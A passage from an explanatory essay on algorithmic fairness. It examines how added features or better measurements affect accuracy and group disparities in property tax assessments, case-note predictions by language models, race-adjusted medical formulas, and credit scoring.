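This makes the result in 907 of 908 counties less surprising. When models predict nearly as well as their features allow, a feature that reduces squared error must also improve the log coefficient by the same proportion. Smith and colleagues mainly measured percentage error and the PRD, but they found much the same pattern with squared error and the log coefficient. The experiments are most useful for showing how often realistic features improve predictions enough to matter.

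The same algebra means that some of the measured regressivity may not be real. Sale prices depend partly on luck and negotiating skill, so an assessor who knew every home's true value would still appear to overvalue homes that sold for less than they were worth and undervalue those that sold for more. Smith and colleagues argue that this distortion should largely cancel out when they compare two models on the same sales. It matters more for the finding that assessments are regressive in 98% of counties.

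### How appeals can raise accuracy and reduce fairness

Owners who think their assessment is too high can appeal. From 2021 to 2023 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners of homes in the most expensive fifth appealed at four times the rate of those in the cheapest fifth. Owners of expensive homes have more tax at stake and often more resources for an appeal. Successful appeals correct the assessments of overvalued expensive homes and leave most other errors in place.

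Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $550,000. The owner of the expensive home appeals and gets the assessment reduced to $500,000. The average error falls from 15% to 10%, but the PRD rises from 1.03 to 1.06. If the two owners split a fixed tax bill in proportion to their assessments, the cheaper home's share rises from 17.9% to 19.4%, although it makes up only 16.7% of the total value.

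Appeals also add new information, such as evidence about a home's condition or comparable sales. They are regressive because this information is added mainly for expensive homes, and only when it lowers the value. Census data, by contrast, cover every home and can raise or lower an estimate.

### A county with a stronger model

The baselines in both experiments were weak. The three-feature model was deliberately simple, and only 16% of the assessment offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use their information well.

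Cook County's assessor already gives its model Census data along with details of the property, location and market. Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work for the assessor, trained models on about 345,000 sales and tested them on 38,290 later ones. They compared a linear regression with LightGBM, the type of model the county uses, which combines many decision trees fitted one after another. LightGBM explained 89% of the variation in prices and the linear model 80%. But the ratio of estimate to price fell by about 9% with each doubling of a home's value under LightGBM, compared with less than 2% under the linear model. Under assessors' standards, the preferred change is within 5%.

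Both models used the same sales and broadly the same information, although the researchers processed the features differently for each. The comparison therefore shows that greater accuracy can come with greater regressivity when the gain comes from a different type of model, not that adding features failed. This complicates Smith and colleagues' advice that assessors adopt tree-based models. They support that advice partly by pointing to fairer assessments in Cook County since its reforms, but those reforms changed the data as well as the model.

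Acevedo Villena and colleagues then kept the features fixed and changed how they trained LightGBM, giving more weight to errors on very cheap and very expensive homes. This roughly halved the regressivity on the later sales, from 8.8% per doubling of value to 4.5%. The share of price variation explained hardly changed (from 89.3% to 89.7%), but the typical error in log prices rose by 3.1%. Whether the fairer model was less accurate therefore depends on how one measures accuracy. Measuring errors in dollars gives the most weight to expensive homes, while measuring them in log prices gives a 10% error about the same weight for any home.

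### From home values to groups of people

Property tax is an unusually favorable setting for reducing disparity without losing accuracy, because a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. A perfectly accurate model also satisfies equalized odds, but it need not satisfy demographic parity, as the lending example showed. If one group owns more valuable homes, accurate assessments will be higher on average for that group, and few people would consider that a fault in a tax on home values.

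The measures of regressivity describe how errors vary with the outcome itself, the sale price, and do not compare groups of people. To look at race, Smith and colleagues compared neighborhoods. After they added Census data, average assessed values fell where more than about 30% of residents were Black and tended to rise elsewhere. Errors fell in both kinds of neighborhood, and the percentage reduction was slightly larger in the predominantly Black ones. Low-income neighborhoods also had lower assessments and the largest percentage reductions in error. But the data do not include the race or income of individual owners, so the benefit might have gone to white or wealthier owners in those neighborhoods. Smith and colleagues suggest that their results are most likely to carry over to other taxes on wealth, such as inheritance taxes.

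### Larger feature sets in benchmark datasets

Research on classification gives more direct evidence about disparities between groups. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, varied the number of features and the amount of training data. Larger feature sets improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the model had too few features.

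These findings are consistent with dividing error into noise, bias and variance, where more data reduce only the variance and can widen a gap between groups. They are less consistent with Chen and colleagues' experiment on the Adult data, where a larger training set narrowed the gap in false negative rates. The effect of more data probably depends on whether the smaller group started with too few examples.

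The 38% is an average relative improvement, so a larger feature set may still have widened a gap in some cases. The improvement also depends on how many features the model starts with. A researcher who starts with very few columns of an existing dataset and restores the others will usually see a large gain, as in the three-feature property model. A developer who already uses every column has to collect new features, which may be less informative than the ones earlier developers thought worth recording.

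Few studies test that situation. In *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies that tried to make models fairer by changing the data. Only six focused on acquiring new features, labels or records of more people. The other 35 reworked existing data, for example by reweighting or removing records, and no study combined the two approaches.

### Case notes about homeless clients

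Written notes are one source of new features, and language models make them easier to use. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) worked with a nonprofit that helps people living on the streets. They predicted which of four outcomes each of 471 clients would reach, from remaining on the streets to permanent supportive housing. They gave each client's record as text to versions of Llama, a family of language models. In some tests they added a summary of the notes outreach workers had written after earlier meetings.

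To measure disparity, Lee and colleagues calculated how often the model predicted each outcome for the clients who reached it. They then compared the rate for each race and gender with the overall rate. The table gives the average and largest differences, in percentage points, before and after they added the summaries.

| Model | Accuracy | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
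| Smaller model, not trained on the task | 33% → 47% | 2.8 → 4.4 | 8.8 → 12.5 |
| Larger model, not trained on the task | 23% → 31% | 1.2 → 3.9 | 11.2 → 10.9 |
| Larger model, trained on the task | 70% → 69% | 7.1 → 2.1 | 20.9 → 9.7 |

For both untrained models, the notes improved accuracy and widened the average gap. Both models started with low gaps, but the larger one, which had the smallest average gap of all, was right less often than random guessing among the four outcomes would be. A model that performs badly for every group has little room for a gap, so an increase from that point does not necessarily mean that anyone is worse off.

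The trained model is a better test, because its accuracy was already higher than the 61% that a random forest reached with the tabular data. Adding the notes cut the average gap by more than two-thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped the model treat groups more evenly. But they held out only 15% of the clients for testing, or about 70 people, and the data contain about four men for every woman. The difference in accuracy is about one client, and with about 14 women spread over four outcomes, a few predictions could account for much of the change in the gaps.

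Lee and colleagues also told the models which column was the most predictive, the best housing placement a client had reached before 2019. For the smaller model without notes, this raised accuracy from 33% to 62% but widened the average gap from 2.8 to 4.2 points. They suspect that past placements reflect unequal access to housing, so a model that relies on them more heavily repeats the inequality. In the trained model with notes, the same hint left accuracy unchanged and widened the largest gap from 9.7 to 47 points. For the smaller model with notes, naming up to ten more columns widened the average gap from 3.2 points to between 3.6 and 5.1.

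## Replacing race and poor measurements with better ones in medicine

Many medical formulas include the patient's race. Some hospitals have removed it, but some researchers warn that removing it makes predictions worse, including for the patients the change is meant to protect. Whether it does depends largely on what race was a proxy for and whether doctors can measure that instead.

### What a group label stands in for

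Suppose a blood test reflects how well an organ works, but also something else, such as diet or muscle mass:

reading = organ function + disturbance

The disturbance averages 10 units in group 1 and zero in group 0. A doctor who cannot measure it might subtract the same amount, c, from everyone's reading. The average error is then 10 − c in group 1 and −c in group 0. Changing c moves error from one group to the other, but the two averages always differ by 10.

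If the doctor uses the group label, subtracting 10 in group 1 and nothing in group 0 makes both averages correct. Individual estimates can still be wrong. A member of group 1 whose disturbance is only 2 gets an estimate that is 8 units too low. If the doctor can measure the disturbance itself, everyone gets the right correction and the label has no further use. Write A for the group, Y for organ function, X for the reading and U for the disturbance. By the earlier test for whether a feature adds information,

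I(A; Y | X) > 0, but I(A; Y | X, U) = 0

A group label can also help when doctors record a feature less reliably in one group, because a model should then rely less on the feature in that group and needs information about who belongs to the group to do so. Recording the feature equally well for everyone removes this reason for using the label.

### Kidney function

Doctors diagnose and stage kidney disease partly by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Studies found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in non-Black participants with the same GFR. The usual explanation was that Black participants had greater muscle mass on average,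 an explanation that *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes as a conjecture.

The standard 2009 equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. If a non-Black patient had an estimated GFR of 55, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would have an estimate of 64. An estimate below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test result could lead to a diagnosis for the non-Black patient but not the Black patient.

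Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this equation with several alternatives, some of which use cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass. They tested the equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. The table uses their results, and each cell gives the figure for Black participants first and for non-Black participants second. A positive error means the estimate was too high. The units are milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface.

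| Equation | Median error | Within 30% of measured GFR | Correct GFR stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 / +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% | 63.2% / 68.5% |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | −7.1 / +0.5 | 86.4% / 89.5% | 59.2% / 68.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 / +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% | 61.8% / 66.7% |
| Cystatin C, without race | +0.1 / −0.7 | 84.6% / 88.9% | 62.5% / 66.1% |
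| Both markers, with race | +2.5 / +0.6 | 88.6% / 92.4% | 67.9% / 70.8% |
| Both markers, refitted without race | −0.1 / +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% | 68.4% / 70.2% |

Some institutions had simply deleted the race term, which left estimates for Black participants 7.1 units too low. Refitting the equation without race raised everyone's estimates by about 3.5 units. This halved the error for Black participants but made estimates for everyone else too high by a similar amount. The difference between the groups' errors stayed at about 7.6 units. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%. As in the blood test example, this changed the size of each group's error but not the difference between them.

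Adding cystatin C to creatinine reduced the difference to 3.0 units and improved accuracy. It also reduced the multiplier for Black patients from 1.159 to 1.08 in the equation that includes race. The equation that uses only cystatin C requires no such multiplier. Cystatin C alone had median errors close to zero in both groups but was no more accurate than creatinine.

Replacing race with cystatin C therefore made estimates more accurate for both groups and narrowed the gap in accuracy between them. Weighted by group size, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 88.9% to 90.8%. A stricter comparison is with the equation that uses both markers and race, which reaches 91.9%. Compared with that equation, leaving out race lowers accuracy by about one percentage point overall, with a 1.9-point increase for Black participants and a 1.6-point decrease for non-Black participants.

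Some of the improvement may come from the data, because the researchers fitted the creatinine equations and the combined equations on different sets of people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, reports a separate study by Hsu and colleagues that supports the same mechanism. In that study, removing race from creatinine equations caused systematic errors, even after the researchers accounted for several other influences on creatinine. When they used cystatin C instead, race was not associated with accuracy. *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR without the Inclusion of Race*, by Pottel, Björk and colleagues, presents an equation that leaves out both race and sex. It was more accurate than commonly used equations in groups of patients from Europe, the United States and Africa.

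However, cystatin C tests were not yet widely used when US kidney organizations chose a replacement. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, their task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine equation. Laboratories no longer need to know a patient's race, but the new equation's error differs more between the groups than the old one's did (7.6 units instead of 3.2), and in the opposite direction.

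Whether that is fairer depends on which errors do more harm. Overestimating kidney function can delay diagnosis and a place on the transplant list, while underestimating it can lead to unnecessary diagnoses and wrongly rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Black patients now face less of the first risk and more of the second, while non-Black patients face the reverse.

### Knee pain and what X-ray grades miss

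A better measurement can also come from data doctors already have. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In a study of 4,172 American patients, Black patients' average pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap. Doctors might conclude that most of the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

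In 2021, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 of these patients' X-rays to predict their reported pain, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from patients left out of training. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% of the original gap. The score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% versus 16%) and education (30% versus 8%) than the radiologists' grade did. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so accuracy and fairness improved together.

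The network did better partly because its target changed as well as its features. Radiologists grade visible damage by fixed rules, while the network learned from patients' pain. The hospital algorithm's target also changed when it switched from predicting costs to predicting illness. The researchers partly allowed for this difference by converting each grade into the level of pain that best matched it in the training data. The network still did better, even when they grouped its scores into five levels like the grades. The X-rays therefore seem to contain information about pain that the grades discard, and the loss of that information matters more for Black patients.

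The network's score also predicted pain better than the grade among patients of the same race, which suggests that the network did not lower the gap only by detecting race from the image. The network accounted for more of the racial gap when its training data included Black patients. It then accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times when it was trained on a set of the same size without any Black patients.

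These scores could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Replacing the grade with the network's score would raise that share to 22%. But the researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit. They also could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on.

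### Family history of cancer

Race may help a model allow for flaws in a measurement that nobody can improve in time. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines the risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer than White participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%), and they were more likely not to know their family history. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years among White participants, but with no difference in odds among Black participants.

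The researchers compared a race-blind model with a race-adjusted one. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-blind model had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and having a family history raised the odds by 26%. The race-adjusted model could weight it differently for each group, and having a family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The race-adjusted model also gave Black participants without a known family history 38% higher odds than similar White participants.

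The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adjusting for race made the scores better calibrated in both groups. It also raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66% to 74%, which could give more of them access to screening.

Within each racial group, the adjusted model was hardly better at distinguishing people who would develop cancer from those who would not. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops cancer gets a higher score than one who does not. Adjustment raised this chance from 60.8% to 61.1% for Black participants and left it at about 61% for White participants. A model can ignore an unreliable feature, but it cannot recover the missing information. If a Black patient accurately reports that their mother had colorectal cancer, the adjusted model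 barely raises their predicted risk. Identifying that patient's risk would take better family histories.

Unreported family histories probably do not explain the whole result. Suppose a family history raised the risk by 74% in both groups, but half of the Black participants who had one did not report it. Only about 6% of Black participants with no recorded history would actually have one, and a reported history would still be associated with a 66% higher risk. False reports, or real differences in the causes of cancer, would have to account for most of the difference between the groups. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history differently and when they added education, income and insurance to the model. They acknowledge that other statistical effects may contribute.

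Medical records are often less complete for some groups of patients than for others. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and completeness of family histories differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. Devices can also be less accurate for some groups. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that uses these readings will reproduce the error.

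### Diabetes screening without a substitute for race

For some diseases, researchers have not found features that can replace race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 American adults. Screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above about 1.5%. A model using only age and body mass index underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients.

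For example, the race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, and so advises against screening. Among Asian patients with that estimated risk, the true rate is close to 2%. Overall, the model fails to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from it, and recommends it for about 9% of White patients who would not.

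A model that includes race and ethnicity corrects these errors but does not equalize selection rates. It recommends screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients because the two groups' risks differ.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, tried to fix the race-blind model by adding more features, including sex, waist circumference, family history, depression, income, health insurance and food security. The scores remained miscalibrated, so these features do not adequately capture whatever race stands in for here. A blood test would largely settle whether a patient has diabetes, but the model is supposed to save the cost of that screening.

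Similar errors appear in much larger datasets. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) tested diabetes models on 477,558 patients. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian and Black patients and was less useful for Asian patients than the model that included it, but it was still better for every ethnic group than no model.

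### How much patients lose

Poorly calibrated scores can have small practical effects. Coots and colleagues valued detecting a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a screening. If a screening costs $100, a patient with a 2% risk gains an average of 70 × 0.02 × $100 − $100 = $40 from being screened. At a risk of 1.43%, the gain is zero. Most patients whose recommendation changes when the model includes race have a risk near this level, so they lose little from a wrong recommendation. Most patients, including 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients, get the same recommendation with or without race in the model.

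Including race in the model was worth about $1.50 per person on average. Asian patients gained about $8 each and White patients $1.60, while Black and Hispanic patients gained only a few cents. These figures assume that detecting diabetes is equally valuable for everyone. If one group benefits more from early treatment, the race-blind model's errors may harm that group more.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. At least 95% of people would get the same decision whether or not the model included race. For heart disease, the benefit of using the race-blind model rather than treating nobody was equivalent to correctly treating 388 more people per 10,000. Including race added the equivalent of 2 more per 10,000.

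Including race matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people with the highest risk of heart disease could get statins, which lower cholesterol, including race would bring a benefit equal to 80 correct treatments per 10,000 Black patients. People just below the cut-off would then benefit substantially from treatment, so ranking them wrongly would do more harm.

The researchers took existing models that use race, assumed their estimates were accurate, and averaged out the effect of race, rather than building the best possible race-blind models. A new race-blind model might lose less because it could include other features that carry some of the same information.

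### Arguments about using race

One argument for removing race from medical formulas is that including it can suggest that racial groups differ biologically, when the differences may reflect living conditions or unequal care. This may stigmatize patients and reduce their trust in doctors. Including race could then do harm even if it makes a model more accurate, for instance if patients avoid care.

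Racial categories are also crude. Inker and colleagues point out that "Black" and "non-Black" ignore the diversity within each group. A correction that is right on average can be wrong for a particular person, like the member of group 1 whose disturbance was only 2. It may also fit a new population poorly. The creatinine equation with race had no systematic error in either group in the data used to develop it, but overestimated GFR for Black participants in the test data. (Differences in how the studies measured GFR may explain part of this.)

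The main argument for keeping race is that removing it does not remove the errors it was correcting. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* notes that developers worry that excluding race could reduce accuracy for every group and especially disadvantage minorities. Racial categories are crude, but applying the same average to everyone ignores even more of the variation between people. Their crudeness is a stronger reason to drop race when doctors can measure the underlying cause instead, as they can with cystatin C.

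A race term can direct care toward a minority or away from it. The term in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier, while the one in the colorectal cancer model raised their estimated risk and would make more of them eligible for screening. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race can widen disparities in other settings, especially if the model is trained on biased outcomes.

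Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone may object to race-based decisions on principle, but they want the downsides of that position to be explicit. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues think the small clinical gain may not justify using race if doing so damages trust. That argument is much weaker for scarce treatments, where leaving race out can harm patients more.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

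New US heart guidelines in March 2026 adopted the PREVENT equations, which do not use race, in place of a calculator that did. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also adds kidney health and zip code, and it draws on data from 6 million patients, while the old calculator relied on studies that enrolled people from 1968 to 1990. Any gain in accuracy could come from these changes rather than from the removal of race. Zip code can also act as a proxy for race where neighborhoods are segregated, although it may capture living conditions more directly than race does.

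*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (2025) instead trained separate models for Black and White patients. A single model underestimated the risk for Black patients, while the separate models were well calibrated in both groups without losing accuracy. This approach needs enough patients in each group to avoid the higher errors that Chen and colleagues saw with separate classifiers.

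*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (2026) warns that models trained on older records may carry forward the race-based estimates of kidney function that doctors no longer use. If those records include the original creatinine levels, developers can recalculate every estimate with the same equation before training. Otherwise, an "estimated GFR" column may mix values from different formulas, and a model can still learn from the old race correction even without race as an input.

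## Changing the data used in lending

Some medical formulas use race in place of a missing measurement. Fair lending laws forbid US lenders to base decisions on race, but lenders can change the other information their models receive. Most of this information comes from credit reports, which list a person's loans and repayments and so contain little about people who have rarely borrowed.

### Why short credit records make scores less accurate

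A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to default. A single card opened last year gives lenders much less evidence about that risk than a dozen loans repaid over 20 years. Lenders call a record with very few accounts a thin file.

Suppose that applicants with long and short records are equally creditworthy on average. In both groups, true creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher is better. Each person's score equals their creditworthiness plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for long records and 1.1 for short ones. The lender's best estimate pulls the score toward the average, and pulls harder when the score is noisier:

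estimate = score / (1 + variance of the error)

An applicant with a score of 2 gets an estimate of 1.6 with a long record but 0.9 with a short one. If the lender accepts applicants with an estimate of at least 1, it accepts 13% of those with long records and 7% of those with short records, although 16% of each group have a true creditworthiness of at least 1. A more lenient lender that accepts any estimate above −1 accepts 87% of those with long records and 93% of those with short records. Noise therefore lowers a group's approval rate when the average applicant is below the cut-off and raises it when the average applicant is above.

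In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, on mortgage applicants. Nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. They measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random defaulter has a riskier score than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

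Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model caused the gap by training their own on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports. Neither fitting a separate model to each group nor giving the smaller group more weight in training meaningfully narrowed the gap, with either a simple or a flexible model. In terms of Chen and colleagues' formula, most of the gap therefore seems to come from noise, which only different information can reduce.

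They then sorted the records into nine types, according to their length, whether they included a mortgage, and any past defaults. The AUC was 0.054 lower for minority applicants, and their larger share of uninformative records accounted for 0.025 of this gap, or 46%. The corresponding figure for the gap affecting low-income applicants was 53%. Thin files explain only part of these percentages. The AUC was 0.72 both for people with one or two accounts and for people with a serious past default, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have either a thin file or a serious past default.

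The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, for whom a score has to predict a first default. Adding records of payday loans did not help. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. In that case, information about income and savings might close the gap, but more records of past loans would not.

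They also simulated mortgage lending with equally precise scores for everyone. This cut the gap in approval rates by up to half, and nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants were loans that lenders had been wrong to refuse. The simulation does not identify any feature that would make scores this precise. It also leaves out the longer-term effect that people who cannot borrow today have less credit history when they next apply.

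### Adding bank-account data

Bank accounts contain information about income, spending and savings that credit reports lack, and people who have never borrowed can have one. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested such data for the research organization FinRegLab. They studied 424,546 Americans who opened a credit account in 2018 or early 2019, and predicted who would default within a year. They turned each person's transactions into 1,976 features, including regular income, the ratio of spending to income, days with a negative balance and time since the last overdraft.

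They added these features to two kinds of model based on credit reports: a logistic regression that used a small selection of the features, and a machine learning model that could use all of them. The table shows the results with and without these features for a lender that accepts anyone with a predicted default risk of up to 3%. "Lower income" means up to $51,000 a year.

| | Logistic regression | Machine learning |
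|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.865 → 0.868 | 0.883 → 0.885 |
| Approved, everyone | 65.2% → 65.7% | 67.7% → 68.2% |
| Approved, Black and Hispanic | 56.7% → 56.7% | 60.2% → 60.7% |
| Approved, white | 69.0% → 69.6% | 71.5% → 71.9% |
| Approved, lower income | 40.3% → 38.5% | 43.0% → 42.0% |
| Approved, higher income | 69.9% → 70.8% | 72.3% → 73.1% |

Adding the bank data improved accuracy slightly, including within each racial and income group, but hardly changed the racial gap in approvals. The gap widened from 12.3 to 12.9 percentage points with logistic regression and narrowed from 11.3 to 11.2 with machine learning. With credit reports alone, switching from logistic regression to machine learning narrowed the gap by one percentage point and improved accuracy about six times as much as adding the bank data to the logistic regression did.

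Adding income made predictions more accurate for people with lower incomes, but it also widened the gap in approval rates between income groups by about two to three points, because approvals fell for the lower-income group. They probably fell because credit reports had understated this group's risk. Among people with no serious delinquency on their record, 1.95% of those with lower incomes defaulted, compared with 0.66% of the rest. Adding income to a model raises its estimate of the lower-income group's risk. The share of lower-income defaulters whom the logistic regression approved fell from 6.7% to 5.6%, so some people avoided loans they could not repay.

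The study provides little evidence about the people whom bank data might help most. Everyone in the sample already had a loan account, and only about 3,000 of those with a credit score had two or fewer credit accounts on file. Zhao and Cochran believe the gains would have been larger with more such people, but could not test this. Models using bank data alone had an AUC of up to 0.80, well below that of the models with credit reports, but for someone without a usable report, the alternative is often a refusal. Surveys suggest that 29 to 32 million American adults have used no mainstream credit in the past year but have bank records that a lender could assess.

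### Education data at Upstart and Earnest

Lenders have also tried using education data to assess people with short credit records. The lending platform Upstart has used such data since it started in 2014. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this led to higher prices for people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the analysis but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

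Before the monitoring began, Upstart grouped schools by the average SAT and ACT scores of their incoming students. It switched to grouping them by graduates' average income, which is more closely related to repayment than a test taken before college. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) also describes an adjustment for "minority-serving institutions", which Upstart defined as schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Upstart compares each of these schools with the average for such schools, and every other school with the average for the rest.

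Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at minority-serving institutions and $50,000 elsewhere. A minority-serving institution whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. This keeps the ranking of schools within each group and removes the average difference between the groups. If that difference helps predict repayment even after accounting for the applicant's other features, the adjustment reduces accuracy somewhat.

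Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single feature in the model worked as a close proxy for race, meaning one that predicts default only or mainly because it correlates with race. But the test could not rule out that the model combined several features into such a proxy. And a model without close proxies can still have unequal results. Relman Colfax compared approval rates with the adverse impact ratio:

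approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

It treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate, and the ratio for Black applicants was below that level. In Zhao and Cochran's study, the ratio for Black and Hispanic borrowers was between 0.81 and 0.84 with all four models, so all four would also have warranted investigation by that standard.

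In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that involved another school-level feature. Earnest's model had used the cohort default rate, the share of a school's former students who default on their student loans. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

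A school's default rate may well predict repayment, but it describes other people. Every applicant from the school gets the same value, so a reliable borrower gets a lower score if former classmates defaulted. Bank data describe the applicant's own finances, so they are easier to defend as a basis for refusing someone, even though Zhao and Cochran's results show that they do not necessarily narrow gaps in approvals.

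### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. Courts ask whether the practice disadvantages a protected group and whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, they ask whether a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need. For a lender, such an alternative could be the same model with different features.

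Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes a way to search for a model with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. The monitor's team trained models on many different combinations of Upstart's existing features and adjusted the settings that control training. (Some algorithms instead select features one at a time by a statistical test.) The team measured each new model's performance and disparities, and ruled out models that performed meaningfully worse, created a large new disparity for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for a particular group.

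The search found a model that reduced the disparity for Black applicants and would probably have been acceptable. It predicted default with almost the same accuracy as Upstart's model, although Upstart also needs to predict early repayment. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended applying the same method to later versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its standard for how much accuracy an alternative may lose.

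The monitor proposed estimating a likely range for the current model's performance and accepting any alternative whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. These standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the current model predicts 8,000 of 10,000 test loans correctly and the alternative predicts 7,950. The current model's accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79.2% to 80.8%, so the monitor would accept the alternative's 79.5%. But both models were tested on the same loans. If the current model alone predicted 100 of them correctly and the alternative alone predicted 50, the difference of 0.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate.

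Upstart's method is better for finding out whether accuracy falls, but the monitor was asking whether the fall is large enough to matter in practice, which a statistical test cannot settle. The monitor's own standard is weak on this question because its range depends on the amount of test data. With 2,500 loans instead of 10,000, the interval in this example would be twice as wide, and the lender would have to accept twice the loss. The problem with Upstart's standard is that developers choose the current model because it scores best on a particular measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warns that a lender that rejects every measurable loss may rarely or never adopt a fairer model.

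A lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a loss in performance it would tolerate for other reasons. Some lenders already do this. If they would keep using a model after its performance had dropped by 5% since development, they accept the same drop in exchange for less disparity. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic UDAP* that others accept a loss of one or two percentage points, or any alternative that beats an earlier version of their own model.

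### What searches find on public data

Gillis and colleagues ran their own searches on the Adult Income data, a set of German credit records and mortgage applications from the Boston area. They trained five types of model with many combinations of features and settings, and used several methods that reduce disparity during or after training. After they discarded the least accurate models, between 250 and 464 remained for each dataset. They plotted each model's accuracy against its gap in selection rates between sexes in the German data and between racial groups in the others.

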